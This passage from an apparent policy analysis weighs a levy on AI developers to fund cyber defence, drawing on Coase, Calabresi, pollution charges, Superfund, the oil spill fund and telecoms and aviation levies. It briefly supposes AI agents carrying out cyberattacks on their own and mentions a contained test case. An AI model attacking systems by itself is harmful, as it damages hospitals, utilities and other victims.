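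This reply is a better argument for charging the industry than for blaming the newest model. Uren reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to find bugs that Mythos had also found. Provos wrote software to organise the models' work, so some of the fall in cost came from his expertise. Several developers and skilled users had evidently been making flaws cheaper to find for some time.

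Cheaper searches for software flaws also make it harder to excuse the software maker. When an expert search cost $50,000, a small company might reasonably have decided against it. If a model can do the same search for $2,000, the company has less reason to skip it and risk criminals finding the flaws first. AI may therefore increase both the danger and what we can fairly expect of software makers.

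### Coase and the cheapest cost avoider

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that asking who caused a harm can be misleading, because the harm results from what both parties do. One of his examples was a dispute between a confectioner with noisy machinery and a doctor who built a consulting room next to it. The noise harmed the doctor, but there would have been no dispute if the doctor had built the room elsewhere, and stopping the noise would harm the confectioner. Coase thought a court should ask which harm was more serious. If the two neighbours could bargain at no cost, they would find the cheapest solution whatever the court decided, although its decision would affect who paid.

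Thousands of hospitals cannot easily bargain with AI developers and software makers, let alone with criminals. When bargaining is too difficult, who bears the cost of harm affects what people do to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Criminals could prevent it for nothing by not attacking, but the law cannot reach most of them.

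In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital stores scans on an unpatched server. Each year there is a 10% chance of an attack through the server that would cost $4 million, so the expected annual loss is $400,000. The table shows what each party, acting alone, could do about this risk.

| Who acts | Action | Yearly cost per hospital | Expected loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
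| AI developer | Screens users more strictly, although many attackers switch to another model | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Software maker | Redesigns the program so that updates need no shutdown | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Hospital | Shuts the server down at night and installs patches | $30,000 | $360,000 | $330,000 |

The developer's action costs the least in total, but it costs 25 cents for each dollar of loss avoided, while the hospital's costs about eight cents. The hospital is therefore the cheapest cost avoider.

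The answer changes if the maker has stopped issuing patches. The hospital would then have to replace the server, at perhaps $450,000 a year, more than the expected loss. If the maker could write a patch for $10 million and 1,000 hospitals needed it, the patch would cost $10,000 per hospital, plus $30,000 to install. The maker should then act first. In the Hugging Face case, the cheapest step was probably for OpenAI to contain its own test.

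The hospital example also shows why it is hard to quantify the harm that AI causes. Suppose the chance of an attack would have been 6% without AI. AI then adds $160,000 to the expected loss from the unpatched server. Patching removes 90% of the risk, so AI would add only $16,000 if the server were patched. The other $144,000 requires both better attack tools and an unpatched server, so neither the developer nor the hospital is its only cause.

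Calabresi's test helps to show who should act, but the hospital may not have $30,000 to spend. With a levy, developers could pay while the hospital does the work. Other hospitals might then put off patching in the hope of a grant, so the fund might have to require them to keep up basic maintenance.

### What AI does for defenders

AI can also save defenders a lot of work. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July break-in and to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Meserole adds that models can sort security alerts, test fixes and rewrite old programs in safer languages.

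Safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A rule that made safeguards stricter or open-weight models scarcer might have stopped some attackers, but it could also have slowed this investigation.

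The balance may shift towards defenders over time. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects a dangerous period while people repair existing software, after which AI will make code harder to exploit than ever. He runs Google Cloud's security products business. Garrity, who is sceptical of some claims about AI, also thinks giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

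The invented figures below show how the effect could vary between organisations and over time.

| Organisation | Year | Extra cost from AI-assisted attacks | Saving from AI-assisted defence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | First | $5 million | $8 million | $3 million gain |
| Large software company | Fifth | $3 million | $12 million | $9 million gain |
| Utility that still receives patches | First | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 loss |
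| Utility that still receives patches | Fifth | $10,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 gain |
| Utility with unsupported controllers | First | $30,000 | Nothing | $30,000 loss |
| Utility with unsupported controllers | Fifth | $60,000 | Nothing | $60,000 loss |

In total, these organisations gain from AI in both years, which would count against a levy meant to match AI's overall harm to security. But the software company's gain does not help the utility with unsupported controllers. A levy meant to share costs fairly could still be justified if it paid for that utility's new controllers and for help to the other utility until AI-assisted repairs caught up.

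## What pollution charges and clean-up funds show

Governments charge polluters either to make them pollute less or to raise money for repairs. A cyber-defence levy could follow either approach, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

### How a corrective charge works

Under Pigou's rule, the charge on each unit of pollution equals the extra harm that unit does to others. In symbols, *t* = *D*′(*E*), where *t* is the charge per unit, *E* is total pollution, and *D*′(*E*) is the harm from one more unit at that level.

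Suppose each kilogram of a factory's smoke costs the neighbours $4. The factory could avoid its first 100 kilograms for $1 each, the next 100 for $3 each and the last 100 for $6 each. If it were charged $4 per kilogram, it would avoid 200 kilograms and pay the charge on the other 100. If it were charged $8, it would avoid those too, spending $6 for every $4 of harm prevented.

The same reasoning applies to the two AI developers in the table, whose figures are invented. The unit here is a dollar of expected harm to others, so the corrective charge is $1 per unit. Developer B can buy a $50 million safeguard that would remove $150 million of expected harm.

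| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm to others | $20 million | $200 million |
| Levy of 1% of revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Corrective charge, no new safeguard | $20 million | $200 million |
| Corrective charge plus cost of the safeguard | Not applicable | $50 million + $50 million = $100 million |

Under the 1% levy, B would pay $100 million whether or not it bought the safeguard, so buying it would raise B's total bill to $150 million. Under the corrective charge, buying the safeguard would cut B's total bill from $200 million to $100 million.

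This result depends on the government noticing the improvement. B will buy the safeguard only if its charge falls by more than $50 million, so officials would have to recognise more than a third of the $150 million reduction in harm. Once B had the safeguard, the government would collect $70 million from the two developers, compared with $200 million from the levy.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

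Sweden has one of the best-known pollution charges. In 1992 it began charging operators of large boilers and gas turbines 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. These gases form when fuel burns at high temperatures, and they damage lungs and contribute to acid rain. The rate rose in 2008 to 50 kronor, about $5.

The state keeps less than 1% of the money to cover its administrative costs and returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce. Suppose two plants produce equal amounts of energy, but one emits 40,000 kilograms and the other 20,000. At 50 kronor per kilogram, they pay 2 million and 1 million kronor. Each gets back 1.5 million, so the dirtier plant loses 500,000 kronor and the cleaner one gains 500,000.

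The refund made a high rate easier for industry to accept. It also left large plants at little disadvantage to smaller competitors, which the government exempted because continuous monitoring was expensive. France charged roughly a hundredth as much per tonne in the 1990s and used much of the money to subsidise pollution-control equipment. At that rate, few plants would have bought the equipment just to avoid the charge.

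Swedish plants responded quickly to the charge. According to the OECD, the share of plants with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later. Emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the first 15 years. Some of the reductions cost almost nothing, because operators could use the new monitors to work out how to adjust their boilers. Local authorities also set limits for individual plants, so the charge was probably not the only cause. Total emissions fell much less than emissions per unit, because the plants produced more energy and the government extended the scheme to smaller boilers.

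Sweden's success would be hard to repeat with a few AI companies. When a plant avoids a kilogram of emissions, it saves 50 kronor, but the refund pool also shrinks by 50 kronor. A plant that produces 1% of the energy loses half a krona of refund, so its net saving is 49.50 kronor. A firm with a share *s* of the output keeps a fraction 1 − *s* of the saving. A frontier developer with 40% of the market would therefore keep 60 cents of each dollar of levy it avoided by preventing harm.

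A full refund would also leave no money for other organisations' defences. A government could keep half and refund the rest, but developers would then have more reason to resist a high rate.

### Superfund

The American Superfund law was mainly meant to pay for cleaning up existing pollution. Congress passed it in 1980, after residents of Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that their neighbourhood stood on an old chemical dump. Karwacki and Mayland explain in *Superfund Climate Acts Under Threat* that the companies that owned a contaminated site, or that produced, transported or disposed of the waste, must pay for the clean-up. They may owe money even if they broke no law at the time, and one company can owe the full cost if the damage can't be divided among those responsible.

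Some of the companies responsible for polluted sites had closed and others could not be identified, so Congress set up a trust fund. It was financed by taxes on crude oil by the barrel and 42 chemicals by the ton, and later also by a small tax on large companies' profits. Chemical makers paid the same tax on each ton however safely they handled their waste, so the tax gave them little reason to be careful, much less than liability did.

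The taxes expired at the end of 1995. The trust fund's uncommitted balance fell from about $4.7 billion in 1997 to under $200 million in 2007, and ordinary taxpayers covered more of the cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that inflation-adjusted annual funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. Over the same period, the number of clean-up projects completed each year at non-federal sites fell by about 37%.

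Congress revived the chemical taxes in 2022 at twice their old rates, to between 44 cents and $9.74 per ton. The oil tax returned in 2023 at 16.4 cents per barrel, with later increases for inflation. Congress also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spend the receipts without a new vote each year. It then cut the programme's ordinary budget from about $1.28 billion in 2023 to $538 million in 2024, on the grounds that the taxes would make up the difference. A cyber-defence levy could lead to similar cuts, so earmarking its revenue would not by itself ensure that hospitals and utilities received more help overall.

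Disputes over who should pay also used up a lot of money. The research institute RAND found that insurers spent about $470 million on Superfund matters in 1989, and that 88% of it went on legal and other transaction costs, including disputes with policyholders over whether old policies covered the pollution. A later RAND study of 18 sites found that transaction costs made up 32% of the companies' own spending.

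The economists Currie, Greenstone and Moretti found in 2011 that the clean-ups reduced birth defects among babies born within two kilometres of a site by roughly 20–25%. Greenstone and Gallagher had earlier found that the clean-ups did little to raise local house prices. By 2025, the EPA had removed about 460 of some 1,800 sites from its list of the most serious cases.

Companies' liability can grow long after they have sold a product. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to classify two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. The law blog Gravel2Gavel notes that the court did so despite uncertainty about clean-up costs.

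### The oil spill fund

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a simpler scheme. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The following year, Congress gave the government a fund it could use without waiting for a court to decide who was responsible. A charge of 5 cents per barrel of oil supplied most of the money, and later laws raised the charge to 9 cents. A refinery that received 200,000 barrels a day would pay about $6.6 million a year at the higher rate.

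The Coast Guard can draw up to $50 million a year from the fund for emergencies without a vote in Congress. The fund also pays people who have lost property or income if the company responsible does not compensate them. The government then tries to recover the money from that company. Owners can escape liability if they took proper care and an unrelated third party was the sole cause of the spill, in which case the fund may have to bear the cost.

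The GAO counted 51 spills between 1990 and 2006 that each cost more than $1 million. Together they cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion. The companies responsible paid 72–78% of this, and the fund paid the rest. After the much larger Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the government paid for its response from the fund and billed BP.

Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the charge of 9 cents a barrel probably contributed little. At an oil price of $70 a barrel, the charge is about 0.13% of the price, and a shipping company pays no less for using a safer tanker. The same law required new tankers to have double hulls and increased how much companies could owe after a spill.

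Like Superfund, the fund went without its main source of income for long periods. The government did not collect the charge for most of the time between 1993 and 2006, and Congress let it lapse at the end of 2017 and again at the end of 2018. A 2019 law restored it for one year, and a 2020 law extended it until the end of 2025.

The charge also left out oil from tar sands, which the tax authorities decided in 2011 did not meet the law's definition of crude oil. The fund still had to be ready to pay for spills of that oil. In 2010 a pipeline carrying it had burst in Michigan and polluted the Kalamazoo River. An AI levy with a narrow definition of a frontier model could leave a similar gap if criminals did most damage with models just outside that definition.

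### Climate superfund laws

Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 to make large fossil-fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change. Frazier used Vermont's law as the model for his AI Superfund. The two laws are closer in purpose to a cyber-defence levy than the older funds, because much of the money would protect people from future harm. The Vermont Legislature's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* includes projects that help households and businesses prepare for disasters. Neither state's law has yet paid for any such project.

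| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Fossil-fuel extractors and oil refiners responsible for at least 1 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases | Similar companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons |
| Period | 1995–2024 | 2000–2024 |
| Total charge | The state's costs from the emissions, still to be calculated | $75 billion, or $3 billion a year for 25 years |
| How companies divide the cost | In proportion to their emissions | In proportion to their emissions |
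| Position in autumn 2026 | Awaiting a court ruling | Blocked by two federal courts; state appealing |

Vermont first has to work out what climate change has cost it. According to Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont’s Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025), the state's consultants use attribution science, which estimates how much greenhouse gases have raised the chance of a heatwave or flood. For example, if a flood that costs $100 million used to have a 1% chance each year and now has a 2% chance, half of the present risk comes from climate change, so an estimate might attribute $50 million of the damage to it. A company whose fuel had produced 2% of the emissions would then owe $1 million.

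The science is much better for heatwaves than for floods, which are Vermont's main problem. According to VTDigger's *Final reading Vermont's climate superfund comes with complications* (2025), the state's deputy treasurer told lawmakers that much of the research on flooding in Vermont's mountain valleys did not exist yet. Officials asked for another year. The Vermont Agency of Natural Resources also asked for more staff and more flexible deadlines in its *2025 Feasibility Report Act 122*. Frazier wrote in 2024 that Vermont hoped to know the total, and each company's share, by January 2025, but the treasurer's estimate is now due by 15 January 2027, according to the Vermont Legislature's *State Treasurer report on the cost to Vermont*.

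New York avoided part of this delay by writing the total into its law. A company responsible for 5% of the covered companies' emissions would have owed $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. Officials would still have needed to estimate each company's emissions, but not the cost of any particular flood.

Both states charge for past emissions, so the laws cannot change what companies did then. NRDC, an environmental group involved in the case, reports in *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law* that a lawyer defending Vermont's law called it "a one-time financial assessment". Selling another barrel of oil would not increase a company's bill, so the company would have little reason to raise its prices or sell less. But a company that expected more such laws might behave differently.

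### The court challenges

Federal judges in New York have ruled against that state's law twice. In the first case, brought by 22 states, business groups and a coal producer, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes held on 31 August 2026 that federal law overrides the state's (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*). She found "very little daylight" between the new law and New York City's attempt to sue oil companies over climate damage, which an appeals court had already rejected. She also found that the federal Clean Air Act did not allow a state to demand compensation for emissions that crossed its borders, and that the state could not charge foreign producers because foreign affairs belong to the federal government.

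The companies could sue before they received a bill. The Climate Litigation Database's *West Virginia v. James* notes that a 2023 memorandum had named some of them as likely payers, which helped to show they had good reason to expect a bill.

The federal government brought the other case. New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating them. On 23 September Judge Kevin Castel rejected this distinction and also ruled against the state, according to Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. He permanently barred officials from enforcing the law. New York appealed against both rulings on 23 October.

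Vermont's law faces similar challenges. A federal judge held a hearing on 30 March 2026, and the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Vermont* listed no ruling by mid-October. About ten other states have considered such laws.

On 5 October, the Supreme Court heard a case that may settle some of the questions. Exxon Mobil and Suncor want it to stop a lawsuit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, over the effects of climate change. Kusnetz (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide the future of more than two dozen similar claims. The justices seemed reluctant to say that the Constitution prohibits such lawsuits, but questioned whether the lawsuits could succeed, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*.

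The New York rulings would not necessarily prevent a state from charging AI developers. They depend heavily on the Clean Air Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law on the harm AI does to other people's computers. Congress could still pass one. A state that tried to bill a Chinese developer might also face the same objection about foreign affairs.

A state charge on future sales within the state would probably be safer from legal challenge than one on a company's past activity around the world. In August 2026, a federal court upheld an Oregon law that makes producers help pay for recycling their packaging. The companies' arguments concerned interstate trade and due process, so the ruling does not resolve the objections that defeated New York's law. A levy passed by Congress would avoid most of these conflicts between state and federal power.

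A national levy would have to treat foreign companies fairly. In 1986 Congress set Superfund's oil tax at 8.2 cents per barrel for domestic oil and 11.7 cents for imports. An international trade panel ruled against the difference the next year, and Congress later set both rates at 9.7 cents. But the panel allowed the United States to tax imports made from chemicals that it taxed at home. A government that treated foreign and domestic developers equally could therefore charge foreign developers for sales to its residents, if it could collect the money.

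### How well the comparison fits AI

The older schemes differ from a cyber-defence levy in several ways that matter for its design.

| Question | Sweden's charge | Superfund and the oil fund | Climate superfund laws | Cyber-defence levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure the harmful output? | Yes, with a monitor at the plant | They count barrels and tons, but these do not measure harm | They can estimate it from fuel production | No reliable measure exists |
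| Do they know the source? | Yes | Usually, from records or the site itself | For total emissions, but not for one flood | Sometimes |
| Does somebody choose to cause the harm? | No | Rarely | No | Yes, except when an AI agent attacks by itself |
| Can victims do much to reduce it? | Very little | A little | Yes, by adapting | Yes, often at low cost |
| Does the same activity help outsiders? | Yes, by supplying energy | Yes, through useful products | Yes, by supplying energy | Yes, and it can prevent the same kind of harm |

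The greatest obstacle to a corrective charge on AI developers is measuring the harm. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so it makes sense to divide the cost among emitters according to how much they emit. But the same amount of AI output might help one person steal a hospital's records and another repair a browser.

A government can easily measure other things, such as electricity use, but these may have little to do with the harm. Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already record electricity use, though it is harder to tell how much is for AI. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres would penalise those that run on clean energy. Electricity use would be an even worse measure of cyber risk, because a developer could use a great deal of electricity to serve harmless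 customers.

Swedish officials assumed that a plant had a high rate of emissions if it did not install an approved monitor, so most plants preferred to prove that their rate was lower. A government could likewise assume that an AI model was easy to misuse until its developer showed otherwise. But safety tests cannot measure the risk of misuse as directly as a monitor measures pollution, because they cover only the methods that the testers tried.

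Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if a model caused no safety problems within a set period. They compare this with bottle deposits; in Michigan, customers returned 95% of bottles after one year. A shop can see when a bottle has been returned, but a government might refund a developer whose model criminals had used without anyone noticing.

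Attackers also make it harder to judge whether a safeguard has worked, because they can switch to another model. By contrast, when a Swedish plant cuts its emissions, the gases do not move to a dirtier plant next door. Suppose Developer B's safeguard removes $150 million of harm from its own model, but attackers then do $120 million of that harm with an open-weight model. Total harm falls by only $30 million, which is less than the safeguard cost. B still cuts its bill by $100 million, because it is charged only for harm done with its own model.

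Economists usually advise governments against using the revenue from a corrective charge to repay all of a victim's losses, because the victim would have less reason to prevent them. Suppose a clinic could spend $30,000 on backups that would reduce its expected losses by $100,000. If a fund repaid 80% of any loss, the backups would save the clinic only $20,000, less than they cost, so it might not buy them. A grant to buy the backups would avoid this problem, although other clinics might then delay buying backups in the hope of getting a grant.

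A corrective charge should also account for benefits to outsiders. Sweden does this in a rough way by basing its refunds on useful energy. An AI scheme could give developers credit for each flaw their models helped repair in other companies' software. Developers would then have a reason to report many trivial repairs, and Claude already rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Independent engineers would have to check the repairs, which would take them away from other security work.

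### Which parts could carry over

A clean-up fund avoids most of these problems because it needs much less measurement. The tax authorities have to count barrels of oil, but not predict which tanker will run aground. Similarly, a government could set a cyber-defence levy by the amount it wanted to spend, without estimating how many attacks each model would assist. But such a levy would do little to change how developers behave. Sweden's plants installed equipment because each kilogram of pollution they avoided saved them money, whereas a shipping company's safety record does not affect the oil charge.

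The oil spill law uses a charge to raise money and separate tools to prevent spills. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and another rule requires tankers to have double hulls. An AI law could combine a flat levy with liability and safety rules in the same way.

A cyber defence fund could also copy the American oil fund's emergency account. Suppose attackers disabled a rural utility's pumps and an engineer could restore them for $40,000. The fund could pay at once, then bill a developer if investigators found that its own agents had carried out the attack. The utility would get help faster than through a lawsuit, without having to prove anything first. To prevent such attacks, the fund would also need to make grants in advance, which is not the oil fund's main purpose.

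Superfund and the oil fund suggest that a levy should not expire every few years. A lapse would particularly damage cyber defence, which has running costs such as technicians' pay. Congress would also need to commit to maintaining its ordinary spending on security, although a later Congress could reverse that commitment.

An AI fund would probably recover much less of its spending than the oil fund has. Suppose each had to spend $1 billion. If the companies responsible for oil spills repaid 75%, roughly the share they paid in the GAO's sample, the charge on oil would have to raise the other $250 million. If investigators could trace so few cyberattacks that AI developers repaid only 5%, the AI levy would have to raise $950 million, and careful developers would pay much of it.

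## What levies for shared infrastructure and security show

Governments also charge industries that have harmed nobody, to fund a network or protection that many people rely on. A cyber-defence levy based on this idea would not need proof that AI developers had added to other organisations' losses, but it would need another reason to charge those developers.

The table compares four such levies. Nigeria withdrew its order to collect the charge before it took effect.

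| | US Universal Service Fund | US aviation security fee | Nigeria's cybersecurity levy | UK Economic Crime Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hands over the money | Telecoms companies | Airlines, which collect it from passengers | Banks and payment companies, from customers' transfers | Firms regulated for money laundering |
| Base | Interstate and international telecoms revenue | One-way trips | Value of electronic transfers | UK revenue, in bands |
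| Rate | 42% in the last quarter of 2026 | $5.60 per trip | 0.5% | £10,200 to £1 million a year |
| Yearly yield | $8–9 billion | About $4.5 billion | Nothing under the 2024 order | £96.9 million in 2024–25 |
| Who spends it | A non-profit company, under government rules | The airport security agency, airports and the Treasury | A fund run by the National Security Adviser's office | Police, prosecutors and other public bodies |

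### The Universal Service Fund

Telephone companies earn more in cities than in the countryside because more customers share the cost of the lines. American regulators once compensated for this by keeping some prices above cost and others below it, so a New York brokerage making long-distance calls subsidised small-town households. In 1996 Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with an open charge on telecoms companies, as the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The money supports rural networks, schools, libraries and rural health care, and funds a discount of $9.25 a month on phone bills for most eligible low-income customers.

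The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the rate every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international services. At a rate of 25%, a company that expects $100 million in such revenue owes $25 million.

Companies pay less than the published rate suggests. They report the charges they pass on to customers as revenue, so the FCC deducts a share of reported revenue to avoid charging them twice. The deduction was about 27.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Contribution Factors*, a page by the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which runs the fund. A company that reported $100 million in revenue would have paid 38.8% of about $72 million, which is $28 million.

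### A shrinking base and a rising rate

The Universal Service Fund (USF) contribution factor was 25.2% at the start of 2022. It rose to 42% in the last quarter of 2026 and is due to reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*; *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

The main reason is that the revenue on which companies pay the levy has been shrinking. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) reports a fall of more than 47% since the end of 2015. During 2026 the quarterly base fell by a further 9%, from $7.60 billion in the first quarter (TLP, *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor*, 2025) to $6.91 billion in the last (USAC, *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base*, 2026).

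If a fund needs $2 billion a quarter, a base of $10 billion requires a rate of 20%, and a base of $5 billion requires 40%. The higher rate makes the charged services more expensive, which gives customers another reason to leave and can shrink the base further.

Congress expected technology to change, and let the FCC update the services that the fund supports. The fund now spends much more on broadband than on voice calls, but still collects its money mainly from voice. An AI levy could have the same problem. If a law charged only chatbot subscriptions, the levy's base would shrink as companies sold the same models inside office software or as agents that worked for a fixed fee. A base that covered all revenue from AI models would last longer, but officials would have to decide how much of an office program's price was for AI.

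### Two court rulings

Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to tax, because the 1996 law set no limit on the rate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. The law requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the Court held that this word sets both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC must cover the cost of the programmes and may not collect more. The maximum constrains the FCC because the law also describes who should receive help and what kinds of service the fund may buy. The Court added that its answer would be the same whether the charge was a tax or a fee.

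Under this ruling, Congress could let an agency adjust a cyber-defence levy each year to meet the cost of a programme, as long as the law was reasonably specific about the programme. The law would be much more likely to be upheld if it listed small water utilities and rural hospitals as recipients, and replacement equipment and staff training as eligible costs, than if it directed the agency to raise enough to improve national cyber security.

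The Supreme Court also accepted USAC's part in the scheme, because the FCC makes the final decisions. But on 15 October 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Consumers' Research v. FCC* (Clement, 2026) that the Government Corporation Control Act required Congress to authorise USAC specifically, which it had never done. The court cancelled the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025, because the FCC had used USAC's figures to set it.

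The ruling directly affects only that quarter. Consumers' Research has also challenged later rates, and Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason why the same argument would not defeat them. On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case. According to Neenan (2026), in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*, the FCC warned that the ruling, due to take effect the following week, could disrupt the fund immediately.

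USAC had run the fund for nearly 30 years by then. Congress could avoid this particular risk in a cyber-defence law by naming the body that would collect and distribute the money.

### The schools and libraries cybersecurity pilot

The Universal Service Fund has already paid for other organisations' cyber defences. In June 2024 the FCC voted 3–2 to provide up to $200 million over three years to schools and libraries, as Livesay (2024) reports in *FCC cyber grant pilot program for K-12 schools to collect metrics*. The FCC wanted to find out which equipment and services would help, and whether universal service money was suitable for funding them. The fund had already collected the $200 million but not used it, according to THE Journal's *FCC Cybersecurity Pilot Participants Selected* (2025).

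This may be the closest precedent for a cyber-defence levy. A compulsory charge on technology companies paid for the security of organisations with small budgets, and nobody had to show that the companies had caused any attacks.

The next table shows the funding at each stage from application to payment. The application figures come from an FCC filing, the date of the first awards from USAC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026), and the September 2026 figures from Funds For Learning (2026), a consultancy that advises schools on such programmes.

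| Stage | Date | Schools, libraries and groups of them | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | By 1 November 2024 | 2,734 | $3.7 billion requested |
| Selected | January 2025 | 707 | Up to $200 million available |
| First awards | 17 December 2025 | Some of the 707 | $18.7 million |
| Total awards | By 1 September 2026 | 570 | $129.5 million |
| Payments | By 1 September 2026 | 233 | $38.6 million |

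Applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the budget. That suggests great need, but the total is a poor estimate of what they would have spent. The average application was for about $1.35 million, while the selected organisations later submitted detailed requests averaging about $211,000, or about $149 million in total. The FCC limited each participant's budget, which would explain part of the difference. Organisations may also ask for more when an estimate isn't binding.

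As a result, the FCC turned away 2,027 applicants and then failed to award $70.5 million of the budget. Most of the gap arose because the selected organisations asked for too little to use up the budget, though the FCC also rejected or reduced some requests and participants cancelled others. The unused money could have paid for about 880 more awards of $80,000, roughly the median size. A cyber-defence fund could reduce this waste by keeping a waiting list.

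The pilot was also slow. The first awards came 18 months after the vote, and after nearly 27 months only 19% of the $200 million had been paid out. Payments lag because suppliers usually have to deliver equipment or services before anyone can invoice USAC. Schools drew money fastest for firewalls, which they buy once, and slowest for monitoring services, which they pay for by subscription. Even so, a fund that took 18 months to make its first award would be little use against an exploit that a model can build in hours. It would be better suited to slow work, such as replacing a utility's old pump controllers.

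Large organisations received much of the money. The 25 with the biggest awards got 35% of it, though they were fewer than 5% of recipients. But 146 rural organisations also received awards, and by September they had drawn 33% of their money, compared with 29% for urban ones. Small rural organisations can evidently use such a fund once they have an award. However, these organisations had all managed to apply, and a utility with one part-time technician might not.

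None of these figures measures security. To find out whether the money reduced attacks, the FCC could compare participants with similar applicants that it turned away. The two groups might still differ in other ways, because the FCC did not choose participants at random. The FCC would also need reliable records of attacks from the schools it turned away, which might see no reason to report them.

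### The aviation security fee

Airline passengers in the United States pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip, up to $11.20 for a return journey. The fee began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Not all of the money goes to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers.

A 2013 law diverts a fixed part of US passenger security fee revenue from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In the 2026 financial year, the first $1.64 billion goes to the government's general budget to reduce the deficit, according to PolitiFact. Another $250 million reimburses airports for screening equipment costs, and the TSA gets what is left. National Taxpayers Union's *Bill Would Ensure Passenger Security Fee Revenue Is Spent on Aviation Security* (2026) puts total receipts at roughly $4.5 billion a year, which would leave about $2.6 billion for the agency.

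The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) estimates that Congress has diverted about $15 billion in Security Fee funds from the TSA since 2014. Nextgov's *Diversion of Security Fee funds from TSA harms screening tech adoption* (2025) reports that the TSA's former head, David Pekoske, blamed the diversion for slow progress on new identity-checking equipment, which he did not expect to reach every airport until 2049.

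The fee travellers pay has never come close to covering the TSA's costs. Congress gave the agency $11.5 billion for 2026, according to AAAE's *Appropriations Leaders Unveil Final FY26 DOT/FAA and DHS/TSA/CBP Spending Bills*, so even the whole $4.5 billion from the fee would cover only about 39% of that. Airports Council International therefore overstates the problem when it argues in *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026) that travellers in effect pay twice, once through the fee and again through the taxes that fund the TSA. Ending the diversion would leave the agency no better off if Congress cut its other funding by the same amount, much as it cut Superfund's ordinary budget when the chemical taxes returned.

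The complaint about trust is stronger. Passengers accepted a charge for security, and a later Congress spent over a third of the revenue on something else. If a legislature did the same with a cyber-defence levy raising $500 million a year, the fund would lose about $182 million a year, enough for some 900 grants of $200,000.

Governments find it hard to stop diverting levy money once they rely on it. The Biden and Trump administrations both proposed to end the diversion, but the 2026 spending law kept it. The diversion expires in 2027 under current law, and the House committee responsible for spending opposes an extension, according to AAAE's *House FY27 DHS Appropriations Report Released*. A Senate bill would go further by reserving $250 million of the fee each year until 2036 for checkpoint equipment. The TSA could spend this money without another vote in Congress, according to the Congressional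 Budget Office. A cyber-defence law could reserve levy revenue in the same way.

### Nigeria's cybersecurity levy

Nigeria has the clearest example of a national levy specifically for cyber security. Its Cybercrimes Act of 2015, amended in 2024, requires a levy on electronic transactions to finance a National Cybersecurity Fund, according to KPMG's *Central Bank issues guidance on the collection and remittance* (2024). On 6 May 2024 the central bank ordered banks and payment companies to start deducting 0.5% from customers' transfers.

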